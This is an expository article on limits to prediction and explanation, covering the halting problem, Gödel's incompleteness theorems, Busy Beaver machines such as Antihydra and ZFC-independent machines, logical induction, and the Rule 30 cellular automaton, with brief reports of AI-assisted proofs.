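# Undecidability, unprovability and computational irreducibility as limits on prediction and explanation

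## What can limit a prediction: the basic terms

A system's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its rules are fixed and fully known. Mathematicians and physicists have described three separate obstacles. Some families of questions about rule-governed systems are undecidable, meaning that no single method correctly answers every question in the family. Some statements about such systems are unprovable from the chosen axioms. And some systems appear to be computationally irreducible, which means that finding their state after many steps takes about as much work as running them through those steps. Proofs that the first two obstacles exist date back to the 1930s. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed the third in the 1980s and conjectured that it is common in nature.

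A short program brings out the difference. It takes the even numbers from 4 upward, one at a time, and looks for two primes that add up to the number in hand (4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3, 8 is 3 + 5). It stops at the first even number for which it finds no such pair. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, so the program runs forever exactly if Goldbach was right. Nothing in it is random. One can ask:

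1. What is its state after a million steps?
2. Will it ever stop?
3. Can a given set of axioms, say the usual ones for whole numbers, prove that it never stops?

Anyone can answer the first question by running the program. Running it also answers the second if the program stops, but it can't show that the program never stops, because a program that is still running may just need longer. For the third question, if the program stops, the record of its run is a proof that it stops, but if it never stops, a proof has to cover infinitely many even numbers, and nothing guarantees that one can be derived from the chosen axioms.

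### Machines, algorithms and proofs

Proving that no algorithm can do a certain job requires an exact definition of "algorithm". Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by simplifying what a person does when calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine which symbol it writes, whether it shifts left or right, and which state it enters next. A finite table of these rules is the machine's program.

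The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives an example with only two working states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and enters state 1. Started on a blank tape, it produces 010101 and so on. All three questions are easy to answer for this machine. After a million steps it has written 500,000 copies of "01" and is back in state 1, on the next blank square. It never stops, because its table gives a next move for every situation, and this reason is also the outline of a proof.

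The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every algorithm. Strictly speaking, nobody can prove it, because it equates an informal idea with a formal definition, but the evidence for it is good. Alonzo Church and others arrived at different definitions of computability that are all equivalent to Turing's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no counterexample. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so if it cannot solve a problem, no real computer can either.

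Turing then showed how to write any machine's table as a string of letters, and the string as a single number. He put this description on the tape of another machine, which looks up the rule that applies, writes out the next state of affairs and repeats. This second machine is called universal because it can imitate every other machine. A program can therefore serve as the input to a program, even to itself, and the proof below depends on that.

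A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is then a finite list of formulas that a machine can check line by line. Two systems that recur in this subject are Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement, it proves either the statement or its negation.

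### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No algorithm can do this. The short proof here follows the sketches in the Stanford encyclopedia and Poonen's *Undecidable problems* (2012).

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect checker, H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly prints "halts" or "runs forever".
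2. Build a new program, D, around H. Given the text of a program p, D first uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text. D then does the opposite. If H prints "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
3. D is itself a program, so it has a text. Run D on that text.
4. If D stops, H must have printed "runs forever" about this very run, and H was wrong. If D never stops, then H, which always finishes, must have printed "halts", and H was wrong again.

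Building D from H takes only routine programming, so the faulty assumption must be that H exists. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also applies to checkers nobody has thought of yet.

Imperfect checkers are still possible. A program can correctly settle the two-state machine above and many harder cases. But every checker fails on infinitely many inputs, by printing a wrong answer or none. If a checker failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for those inputs and get a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

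(A historical wrinkle: textbooks regularly credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects statements to that effect. Turing's own machines computed the digits of real numbers, so the well-behaved ones never stopped. What he proved undecidable was whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. He imagined a machine that uses a supposed tester to find the first, second, third such machine and so on, and copies the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and onward. Sooner or later it reaches its own description, and there it has to copy a digit that it has not yet produced. It gets stuck, although the tester was supposed to guarantee that it never would.)

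### Gödel's theorems

Kurt Gödel published his results about proof five years before Turing's paper. In modern form, the first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains statements the system can neither prove nor refute. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

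Because of the condition about arithmetic, the theorems do not imply that every exact theory is incomplete. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can determine whether any given statement in it is true. Alfred Tarski showed that the same holds for Euclidean geometry in its standard logical form.

Provability is always relative to a system, so the incompleteness theorems do not show that some truths are beyond all proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading a common misunderstanding. Anyone can add an unprovable statement as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A less trivial example is Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of whole numbers, each generated by a fixed rule, all eventually reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, and in 1982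 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. This relativity is less reassuring for ZFC, because a proof of something that ZFC leaves open has to go beyond the methods mathematicians now accept as ordinary.

A statement is independent of a system that neither proves nor refutes it. Suppose somebody showed that "the Goldbach program never stops" is independent of Peano arithmetic. It would follow that the program never stops, because if it did stop, the record of its run would be a refutation in Peano arithmetic. Poonen makes the same point about an equation whose solvability ZFC cannot settle. The equation has no solution, since a solution would prove that the equation is solvable. In both cases, the system itself cannot prove the independence result that the argument relies on. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that a statement is independent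 also shows that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### A family, a statement and a cost

The word "undecidable" can be confusing because logicians have used it both for a statement independent of some axioms and for a problem that no algorithm solves. Here it has only the second sense, which never applies to a single question. For the question "does the Goldbach program stop?", one program just prints "yes" and another just prints "no". One of them is a correct algorithm for the question, even if nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on the mathematics of quantum matter, extends the argument to any finite list of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 possible answer sheets. A separate program can print each sheet, and one of those programs answers all twenty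 questions correctly.

So only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. The halting problem is one such family. Another is the family of questions about whether a given polynomial equation has an integer solution, which Yuri Matiyasevich showed to be undecidable in 1970. Many of these questions are easy. For example, $x^2+y^2=3$ has no integer solution, because the only squares up to 3 are 0 and 1, and two of these add up to at most 2. Undecidability means that no single method answers every question in the family, but it doesn't determine how hard any particular question is.

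Unprovability, by contrast, is a property of a single statement relative to a particular set of axioms. "Is ZFC consistent?" is trivially decidable because it is a single question, yet ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) reports the same combination for a property of quantum systems. Undecidable families of questions also give rise to unprovable statements, and small Turing machines called Busy Beavers provide concrete examples.

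Computational irreducibility is a separate limit from undecidability and unprovability, and concerns how much calculation a prediction takes. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, noted that one can always work out what a physical system will do by simulating each step, and that much of theoretical physics consists of finding shortcuts that take less calculation. But a computer is a physical system too, and in his view it has no general way to predict its own results faster than by running. He concluded that no general shortcut exists for any natural system capable of acting as a computer, so one has to simulate the system or watch it. He called this computational irreducibility and suggested that systems with shortcuts may be the exception. In a later book, *A New Kind of Science*, he distinguished it from chaos, where prediction is difficult because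 the starting conditions aren't known exactly. An irreducible system would take just as long to predict even for someone who knew everything about its start.

Every question that irreducibility concerns is decidable. "What is the state after n steps?" can always be answered by running n steps, and the only issue is how much computation that takes. As Zwirn and Delahaye note in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), for any single value of n, a fast program can always print the stored answer. The state after exactly one million steps, taken alone, is therefore never irreducible. The term describes a process over all values of n, and defining "no faster" precisely takes some care, as the cellular automata Rule 30 and Rule 110 will show.

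A question about the same system can be undecidable if it asks whether something will ever happen, rather than what will happen after n steps. Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which each cell's value is repeatedly updated based on its own value and its neighbours'. One can ask whether a given starting pattern will die out, settle into repetition, or grow forever. In one case Wolfram illustrates, running the automaton for 36 steps is enough to answer this. In general, no number of steps is guaranteed to be enough, because for some automata the question includes the halting problem.

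Limiting the memory removes the undecidability, but often not the difficulty. An automaton with 300 cells, each black or white, has $2^{300}$ possible states, about $2\times10^{90}$. Within that many steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats. Its fate can therefore be decided by running it until a state repeats, but that could take about $10^{90}$ steps, more than any computer could carry out. Problems that are solvable in principle but take far too many steps in practice are called intractable. Real computers have finite memories, so the undecidability of the halting problem does not strictly apply to them, but a machine with a few gigabytes of memory has far too many states for this to help in practice.

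### Predicting and explaining

To predict is to say what will happen. To explain is to say why, in an account shorter than the process itself. A pendulum allows both. For small swings without friction, a pendulum of length $L$ released from rest at angle $\theta_0$ is, after time $t$, at the angle

$$\theta(t)=\theta_0\cos\left(t\sqrt{g/L}\right),$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. To simulate an hour of swinging in steps of a thousandth of a second takes 3.6 million steps. The formula takes one evaluation, and an hour costs no more than a second. It comes with a reason, too: gravity pulls the weight back in proportion to how far it has moved from the lowest point, so wide and narrow swings take the same time, about two seconds for a pendulum one metre long. The mass drops out. A string four times as long doubles the period. One line covers every pendulum of this kind, including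 those that nobody has built.

Prediction is possible without explanation, and vice versa. Running the Goldbach program for a million steps predicts its state at that point perfectly, but doesn't explain why each even number checked so far has been the sum of two primes. Conversely, nearly all the possible orders of 52 cards look disordered, which explains why a well-shuffled pack does, but doesn't help anyone predict the top card.

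A short text is not enough to make an account an explanation. Zwirn and Delahaye discuss the standard measure of such length, the Chaitin–Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand repetitions of "01" have a very short program, but fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten binary digits shorter than the string itself. The record of a simple program's run, however, always has a short description in this sense, consisting of the program and the number of steps. If that counted as an explanation, every short program would explain its own behaviour, however hard that behaviour was to understand.

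Charles Bennett's logical depth, which Zwirn and Delahaye also discuss, is the time a universal machine needs to produce a string from its shortest description. An account of a system's behaviour has to reduce computing time as well as the length of the description. The pendulum formula does both. A few lines of code that must be run for a million steps to see what they do reduce only the length. If no better account exists, the system has an explanatory limit.

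## Busy Beaver machines: facts that a set of axioms cannot prove

The halting problem covers infinitely many questions, but a proof settles one statement at a time. To find particular statements that given axioms leave open, it helps to sort machines by size and study the small ones. The mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game that does this in 1962. Every Turing machine with n working states and two symbols, 0 and 1, starts on a blank tape, meaning one filled with 0s. Some machines halt and the others run forever. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the number of steps in the longest run that halts. It exists for every n because there are only finitely many such machines.

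No algorithm computes BB(n) for all n. If one did, you could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts, you would compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would have run longer than every n-state machine that halts, so it would never halt. This method also covers machines that start with an input, because a machine with some extra states can write any input on a blank tape first. The same argument works with an upper bound on BB(n), so no algorithm can compute an upper bound for all n either.

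Each value is still an ordinary whole number, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. People have been too pessimistic about proving the next value. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five states.

### The fifth value

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine below. It starts in state A and halts when it reads a 0 in state E.

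| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, enter B | write 1, go left, enter C |
| B | write 1, go right, enter C | write 1, go right, enter B |
| C | write 1, go right, enter D | write 0, go left, enter E |
| D | write 1, go left, enter A | write 1, go left, enter D |
| E | halt | write 0, go left, enter A |

This takes 47,176,870 steps. For 35 years nobody could prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, the bbchallenge collaboration, proved it in 2024. Tristan Stérin started the group in 2022, and most of its contributors have no academic post.

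There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but most are redundant. The group's enumeration starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry. It then branches into all the ways of filling that entry, and repeats. This avoids counting separately tables that differ only in unused entries or in the names of their states, and leaves 181,385,789 machines.

The machines that halt are easy to identify at this size, since a computer can run any of them for 47 million steps. For the rest, contributors wrote deciders, which are programs that each prove non-halting for some type of machine. Some deciders look for loops. Most of the others look for a certain kind of set of configurations. A configuration is the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. The set must include the blank start and no halting configuration, and a step from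 any member must lead to another member. A machine with such a set can't halt. For the two-state machine that prints 010101, an obvious choice is the set of all configurations in which the square under the head and every square to its right are blank. The proof needs no other details of the run, such as what is on the tape to the left of the head. One technique of this type, from a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003, settled more than 99.87% of the machines that remained after those with loops were removed.

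No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to prove individually that each one never halts. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps before it falls into a loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines of code.

The whole proof is written for Coq, a program that checks each step of a formal proof. A contributor known as mxdys released it in the spring of 2024. Coq checks proofs that the deciders are correct, then enumerates the machines and runs the deciders. At first this took about 13 hours on a laptop. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only the 121 lines that state the theorem and define its terms.

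### Six states and Antihydra

The longest known halting run of a six-state machine belongs to one that mxdys discovered in June 2025, and Blanchard and colleagues put it at more than $2\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow5$ steps. This number is a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, and the number of twos in it is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The contributors established the bound by reasoning about the machine, since no computer could step through such a run. Knowing BB(6) would therefore not help anyone test six-state machines by running them.

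According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the collaboration had 1,303 undecided six-state machines left on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines count once. Some of these are probably just awkward to analyse. Others are Cryptids, the group's name for machines whose halting depends on a mathematical problem that itself looks hard. Blanchard and colleagues think it lucky that no five-state machine is a Cryptid.

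The best-known Cryptid is Antihydra, a six-state machine that contributors isolated in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behaviour to a rule for two numbers, h and c, which start at 8 and 0. At each step, c increases by 2 if h is even and decreases by 1 if h is odd, and then h is multiplied by 1.5 and rounded down. Antihydra halts if and only if c reaches −1, which happens if, at some point, h has been odd more than twice as many times as it has been even. The first eight values of h are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, after which c is 10.

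Nobody knows how to prove that this never happens. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which is still unproved. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x by 3x + 1, you eventually reach 1. John Conway showed in 1972 that for a general class of Collatz-like rules, no algorithm can decide whether a given start ever reaches 1. His theorem is about the class as a whole, so it doesn't show how hard Antihydra is.

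Antihydra is not computationally irreducible as a Turing machine, so it helps to tell the limits apart. Each application of the rule to h and c covers many machine steps, and their number grows with the square of h. Contributors have applied the rule $2^{38}$ times (about 275 billion), which, by the rule's step counts, covers a number of machine steps about 97 billion digits long. The rule itself also has a shortcut. If h equals $2^t u + v$, then t applications turn the first part into exactly $3^t u$, so the last t binary digits of h determine which of the next t values are even. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg used this to write a program that jumps ahead much faster than applying the rule one step at a time. People therefore have a short description of Antihydra's behaviour that lets them quickly predict its state very far into its run, but they still can't prove that it never halts.

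AI systems have begun to find more machines like this. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, built a system around Google's Gemini models that examines a machine's run, conjectures compact rules that describe it, and proves them in Lean, another proof assistant. For eleven undecided and previously unanalysed six-state machines, the system proved that a Collatz-like rule describes each machine's run exactly. Whether any of them halts remains open. The paper classes them as Cryptids only provisionally, because its criteria omit the collaboration's requirement that experts consider the remaining problem hard.

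Hard problems are sometimes solved. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, is false. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the organisation behind Lean said a day later that it had "full confidence" in it. Decades of failure had been poor evidence that the axioms could not settle the question. The same caution applies to Antihydra and to Blanchard and colleagues' half-joking prediction that nobody will ever prove BB(6).

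### Why some true statements have no proof

A short argument from the halting problem shows that some statements about halting are unprovable. Take any set of axioms that is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements about machines, and whose proofs a machine can check. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the axioms also prove that a machine never halts whenever this is true.

If a sound set of axioms could prove "M never halts" for every machine M that runs forever, an algorithm could solve the halting problem. It would alternate between running M for one step and checking whether the next text in a list of all possible texts is a proof of "M never halts". Eventually it would either see M halt or find a proof that it never does, and soundness guarantees that any such proof is correct. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so at least one machine runs forever although the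 axioms cannot prove it. There are infinitely many such machines, for the same reason that every halting checker fails on infinitely many inputs.

The argument applies to Peano arithmetic, to ZFC and to any stronger sound system that somebody might write down. A new axiom can settle some of the open cases, but others always remain. For each such system, there is also some n beyond which it cannot prove any value of BB(n). Otherwise, it would prove infinitely many values, and you could decide whether any machine halts by searching for a proven value at its size or above and running the machine for that many steps.

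The argument doesn't provide an example, but bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* describes a way to construct one. The machine searches through the theorems of a system for the statement that this very machine never halts, and it halts if it finds that statement. If it halted, the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. So if the system is sound, the machine never halts, and the system never proves that it doesn't.

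### Searching for a contradiction in set theory

Another example is a machine that lists every proof in ZFC and halts if one of them ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. This machine runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

Suppose the machine has k states. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* why set theory can't determine BB(k) either. (ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and the two are equally strong for halting questions.) To prove a value for BB(k), you have to account for every machine with k states, so you would have to prove that this one never halts. Conversely, BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that if you add the true value of BB(k)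 to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, you can prove that ZF is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove by itself. You run the machine for BB(k) steps, find it still running, and conclude that it will never halt. Some short program would print the value of BB(k), but nobody knows its digits.

Such machines have become much smaller since May 2016, when Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built one with 7,910 states. It tested a statement about graphs instead of searching directly for contradictions in ZFC, and relied on a result by Harvey Friedman for which he has published no proof. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 the same month, with a machine that works on set theory itself. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reached 432. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026, at 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine on 21 October. BusyBeaverWiki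 links to proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) for the last three machines, all written with help from AI models.

So ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), but assuming it is sound, it cannot prove the value of BB(215) or any later one. Nobody knows where between 5 and 215 states the limit lies. Aaronson has conjectured that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the value of BB(10). Some machines in this range encode ordinary open problems. A 25-state machine tests Goldbach's conjecture, much like the program described earlier, so any proof of the value of BB(25) would have to settle that conjecture. Antihydra has only six states, but Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative that any six-state Cryptid comes near the limits of what ZFC can prove.

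### Confident forecasts without a proof

Almost any mathematician would readily predict that the 215-state machine will run forever. Mathematicians have used set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in it, and anyone who accepts a theorem because ZFC proves it is already relying on ZFC being consistent. ZFC cannot prove that the machine runs forever. A stronger system can, but someone who doubts ZFC has no reason to trust a stronger system. The forecast is about as safe as any forecast can be, and like most forecasts it rests on experience and understanding.

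For Antihydra the grounds are statistical. Whether h is even or odd looks like the result of a coin toss, even though the rule fixes it completely. Suppose it really were one. Then c would take a random walk, going up by 2 or down by 1 with equal chances, and would rise by half a unit per step on average. Let P(n) be the chance that a walk now at n ever reaches −1. After one step the walk is at n − 1 or n + 2, so

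$$P(n)=\tfrac12P(n-1)+\tfrac12P(n+2).$$

Trying $P(n)=x^{n+1}$ gives $2x=1+x^3$. The solution between 0 and 1 is $x=(\sqrt5-1)/2$, about 0.618. Each further unit of height therefore multiplies the chance of ever halting by 0.618. After $2^{38}$ applications of the rule, c had passed $2^{37}$, which gives a chance below

$$0.618^{\,2^{37}}\approx 2.9\times10^{-28{,}723{,}042{,}565}.$$

Using a shorter simulation, Blanchard and colleagues estimated the probability that Antihydra halts at about $4.8\times10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$. Busy Beaver researchers say that Antihydra "probviously" runs forever, using Conway's blend of "probably" and "obviously".

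The figure holds only if the parities behave like independent coin tosses, and nobody has proved that they do. The question is close to a long-open problem of Kurt Mahler's about the powers of 3/2. Nearly all the remaining doubt about whether Antihydra halts comes from this assumption, and the formula doesn't measure that doubt. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with probability 1 that a machine halts even when it provably never does.

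Statistical arguments of the same type suggest that some six-state Cryptids halt, but only after runs too long for anyone to witness. For another, the estimated chance of halting is 2/5. That machine is harder to predict than the 215-state machine, although only the 215-state machine's behaviour is known to be undecidable in ZFC. Unprovability therefore doesn't imply unpredictability, or the reverse, because a prediction requires evidence that favours one outcome, and that evidence can fall well short of proof.

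### Logical induction: prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory cannot account for this sort of evidence. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, however long the proof. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to describe a reasoner that can be unsure about mathematics and still be reasonable.

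They treat probabilities as prices. For each statement there is a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. A slow process publishes theorems day by day, while traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, judged by every assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit. ("Efficiently" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of the day.)

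*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proofs would be pricing provability. An unprovable statement would be worth nothing in it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by letting traders profit from the logical relations between statements. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10, whichever statement is true. If the prices stayed that low, the trader could repeat this forever. The prices of A and B must therefore rise to a total of at least $1, even though the axioms can never prove or disprove either statement.

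Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can produce such prices for any set of axioms whose theorems a machine can list. They also prove a good deal about how the prices behave:

- The price of every statement settles down to a limit. The limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for statements that the axioms refute, and the limits together obey the laws of probability.
- Prices run ahead of proofs. Take a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but needs longer and longer to do so. The market learns to price "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, even if running the program for n would take until long after.
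- Where no efficient method can find a pattern, prices follow frequencies. If late digits of π are hard to predict, "the nth digit is a 7" ends up at about 10 cents.
- The price of an independent statement stays away from both 0 and 1, by a margin that depends on how complex the statement is.

These results can be applied to the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, with ZFC itself as the axioms. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor becomes nearly certain that the machine will still be running after a million steps, or after any other number of steps that the inductor can compute from the date. But "the machine never halts" is independent of ZFC, so the probability that the inductor assigns to it settles somewhere below 1.

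The algorithm is close to useless for forecasting any actual machine, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently and has no way of choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold in the limit, with poor bounds on how soon its probabilities become good, so they don't determine the probability it assigns to any one statement at a particular step. Someone who wants a probability today that Antihydra halts still has to find a pattern in the machine's run and judge how far to trust it, as the Busy Beaver researchers did.

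## Rule 30 and Rule 110: behaviour with no known shortcut

Antihydra's compact rule lets people jump far ahead in its run, but they can't prove that the run never ends. Some cellular automata are difficult in a different way. Anyone can find the colour of a cell in row n with certainty, but the only known method is to work through the rows above it. Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, which he came across in the early 1980s.

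Rule 30 is an elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind. It consists of a row of black and white cells that extends without limit in both directions. At each step every cell takes a new colour, which depends only on its own colour and the colours of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule gives the new colour for each, so there are $2^8=256$ such rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, this is Rule 30:

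| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, 00011110, is the number 30 in binary, and Wolfram numbers all the rules this way. Starting from one black cell in row 0, the pattern grows by one cell on each side per step:

```
row 0         1
row 1        111
row 2       11001
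row 3      1101111
row 4     110010001
row 5    11011110111
```

For example, the three cells above the middle of row 2 are 1, 1 and 1, so the middle cell is 0. Further down, stripes appear near the left edge, but most of the pattern looks random. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. According to MathWorld, the number of black cells in row n stays close to n, which is about half of the row's 2n + 1 cells.

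### The shortcut in Rule 90

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From one black cell, rows 1 to 4 are 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001. Every second cell in a row is white. If you leave those cells out and number the remaining entries of row t from 0 to t, entry k is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of t. You can therefore find the colour of any entry without computing the earlier rows.

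In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000, 8 is 1000 and 16 is 10000. The only 1 in 8 lines up with a 1 in 1,000, so entry 8 of row 1,000 is black. The only 1 in 16 lines up with a 0, so entry 16 is white. This test comes from a theorem of Édouard Lucas about the numbers in Pascal's triangle. Nersissian (2026) also uses it in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*.

The test works because Rule 90 is additive. The pattern that grows from several black cells is the sum of the patterns that each would produce alone, with two blacks cancelling to white. As a result, two steps of Rule 90 have the same effect as one step that uses the cells two places away on either side, four steps the same effect as one that uses the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. A thousand steps can therefore be made in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps. In each jump, a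 black entry produces two black entries, one with the same number and one whose number is higher by the length of the jump. The black entries of row 1,000 are those numbered with the 64 sums that can be made from the six jump lengths, using each at most once and counting 0. Like the pendulum formula, this method explains the result as well as predicting it.

Rule 30 is not additive. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives the new cell as p + q + r + qr, reduced to 0 if even and 1 if odd, where p, q and r are the three cells from left to right. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, another additive rule with shortcuts. For example, in the column next to the centre of Rule 150's pattern, the nth cell from the top is black when the binary form of n ends in an odd number of zeros. Because of the product, Rule 30's patterns don't add up in this way, so the method used for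 additive rules fails, and nobody has found a replacement.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argued that Rule 30, like many systems in nature, appears to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut exists, not just that nobody has found one. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out a computation as sophisticated as any other. A person or computer predicting the system is also carrying out a computation. Wolfram writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that the predictor would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system to jump ahead of it, which the principle rules out for people and AI alike.

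The principle is a conjecture, and it would be hard to prove without exact definitions of "obviously simple" and "sophisticated". The principle also doesn't establish the conclusion. If two systems are equally sophisticated because both are universal, they can carry out the same computations, but one may need far fewer steps. A universal machine can also behave predictably. If it computes Rule 90 row by row, for instance, the digit test will predict its results. Wolfram grants that universality only guarantees that a suitable starting state exists for each computation. It doesn't determine what happens from a particular start, or how long a result takes. He expects Rule 30 to be universal, but has no proof.

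### The three prize questions

In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30's centre column:

1. Does the column ever start to repeat?
2. Do black and white each make up half of it in the long run?
3. Does finding the nth cell always take at least about n steps of computation?

Running the automaton to row n takes about $n^2$ cell updates.

The numerical evidence agrees with Wolfram's expectations. The first billion cells of the column never settle into repetition, and 500,025,038 of them are black. The number of heads in a billion fair coin tosses typically differs from half a billion by about 16,000, so an excess of 25,038 is unremarkable. All of the roughly four million possible blocks of 22 cells appear in the column within the first 59 million rows. For many years the Wolfram Language used finite versions of Rule 30 to generate its random numbers.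 So, as with Antihydra's parities, statistical forecasts about the column are easy to make but hard to prove.

Most of the progress has been on the first question. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that a cell's colour, its right neighbour's colour and its own next colour together determine the colour of its left neighbour. Suppose two adjacent columns both repeat with the same period from row T onward. Then the column to their left must also repeat with that period, and so must every column further left. But a column m places to the left of the start is white until row m, when the black edge of the pattern arrives. If m is large enough, the column stays white for more than a full period after row T and then turns black, which a repeating column can't do. One column alone doesn't determine its neighbours, so the argument doesn't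 apply to the centre column by itself.

Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, rules out the simplest kind of repetition, a column that stays one colour forever. If a column stays white forever, the sideways rule determines everything to its left, which is either entirely white or has black cells arbitrarily far out. A start with finitely many black cells never produces such a row. A similar argument covers columns that stay black. If all the black cells of the starting row lie within w places of the centre, the centre can keep its first colour for at most w + 2 rows. In Rule 90, by contrast, two black cells with one white cell between them keep that middle cell white forever. Condrey's proof is recent, and the proof assistant Lean has checked only parts of it. It leaves open whether the column could eventually alternate between two colours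 or repeat with any longer period.

*Rule 30* (Das, 2022) claimed to have answered the first question, but Condrey still described it as unresolved in September 2026. The question may not stay open for long, because Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported in November 2026 that mathematicians using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September.

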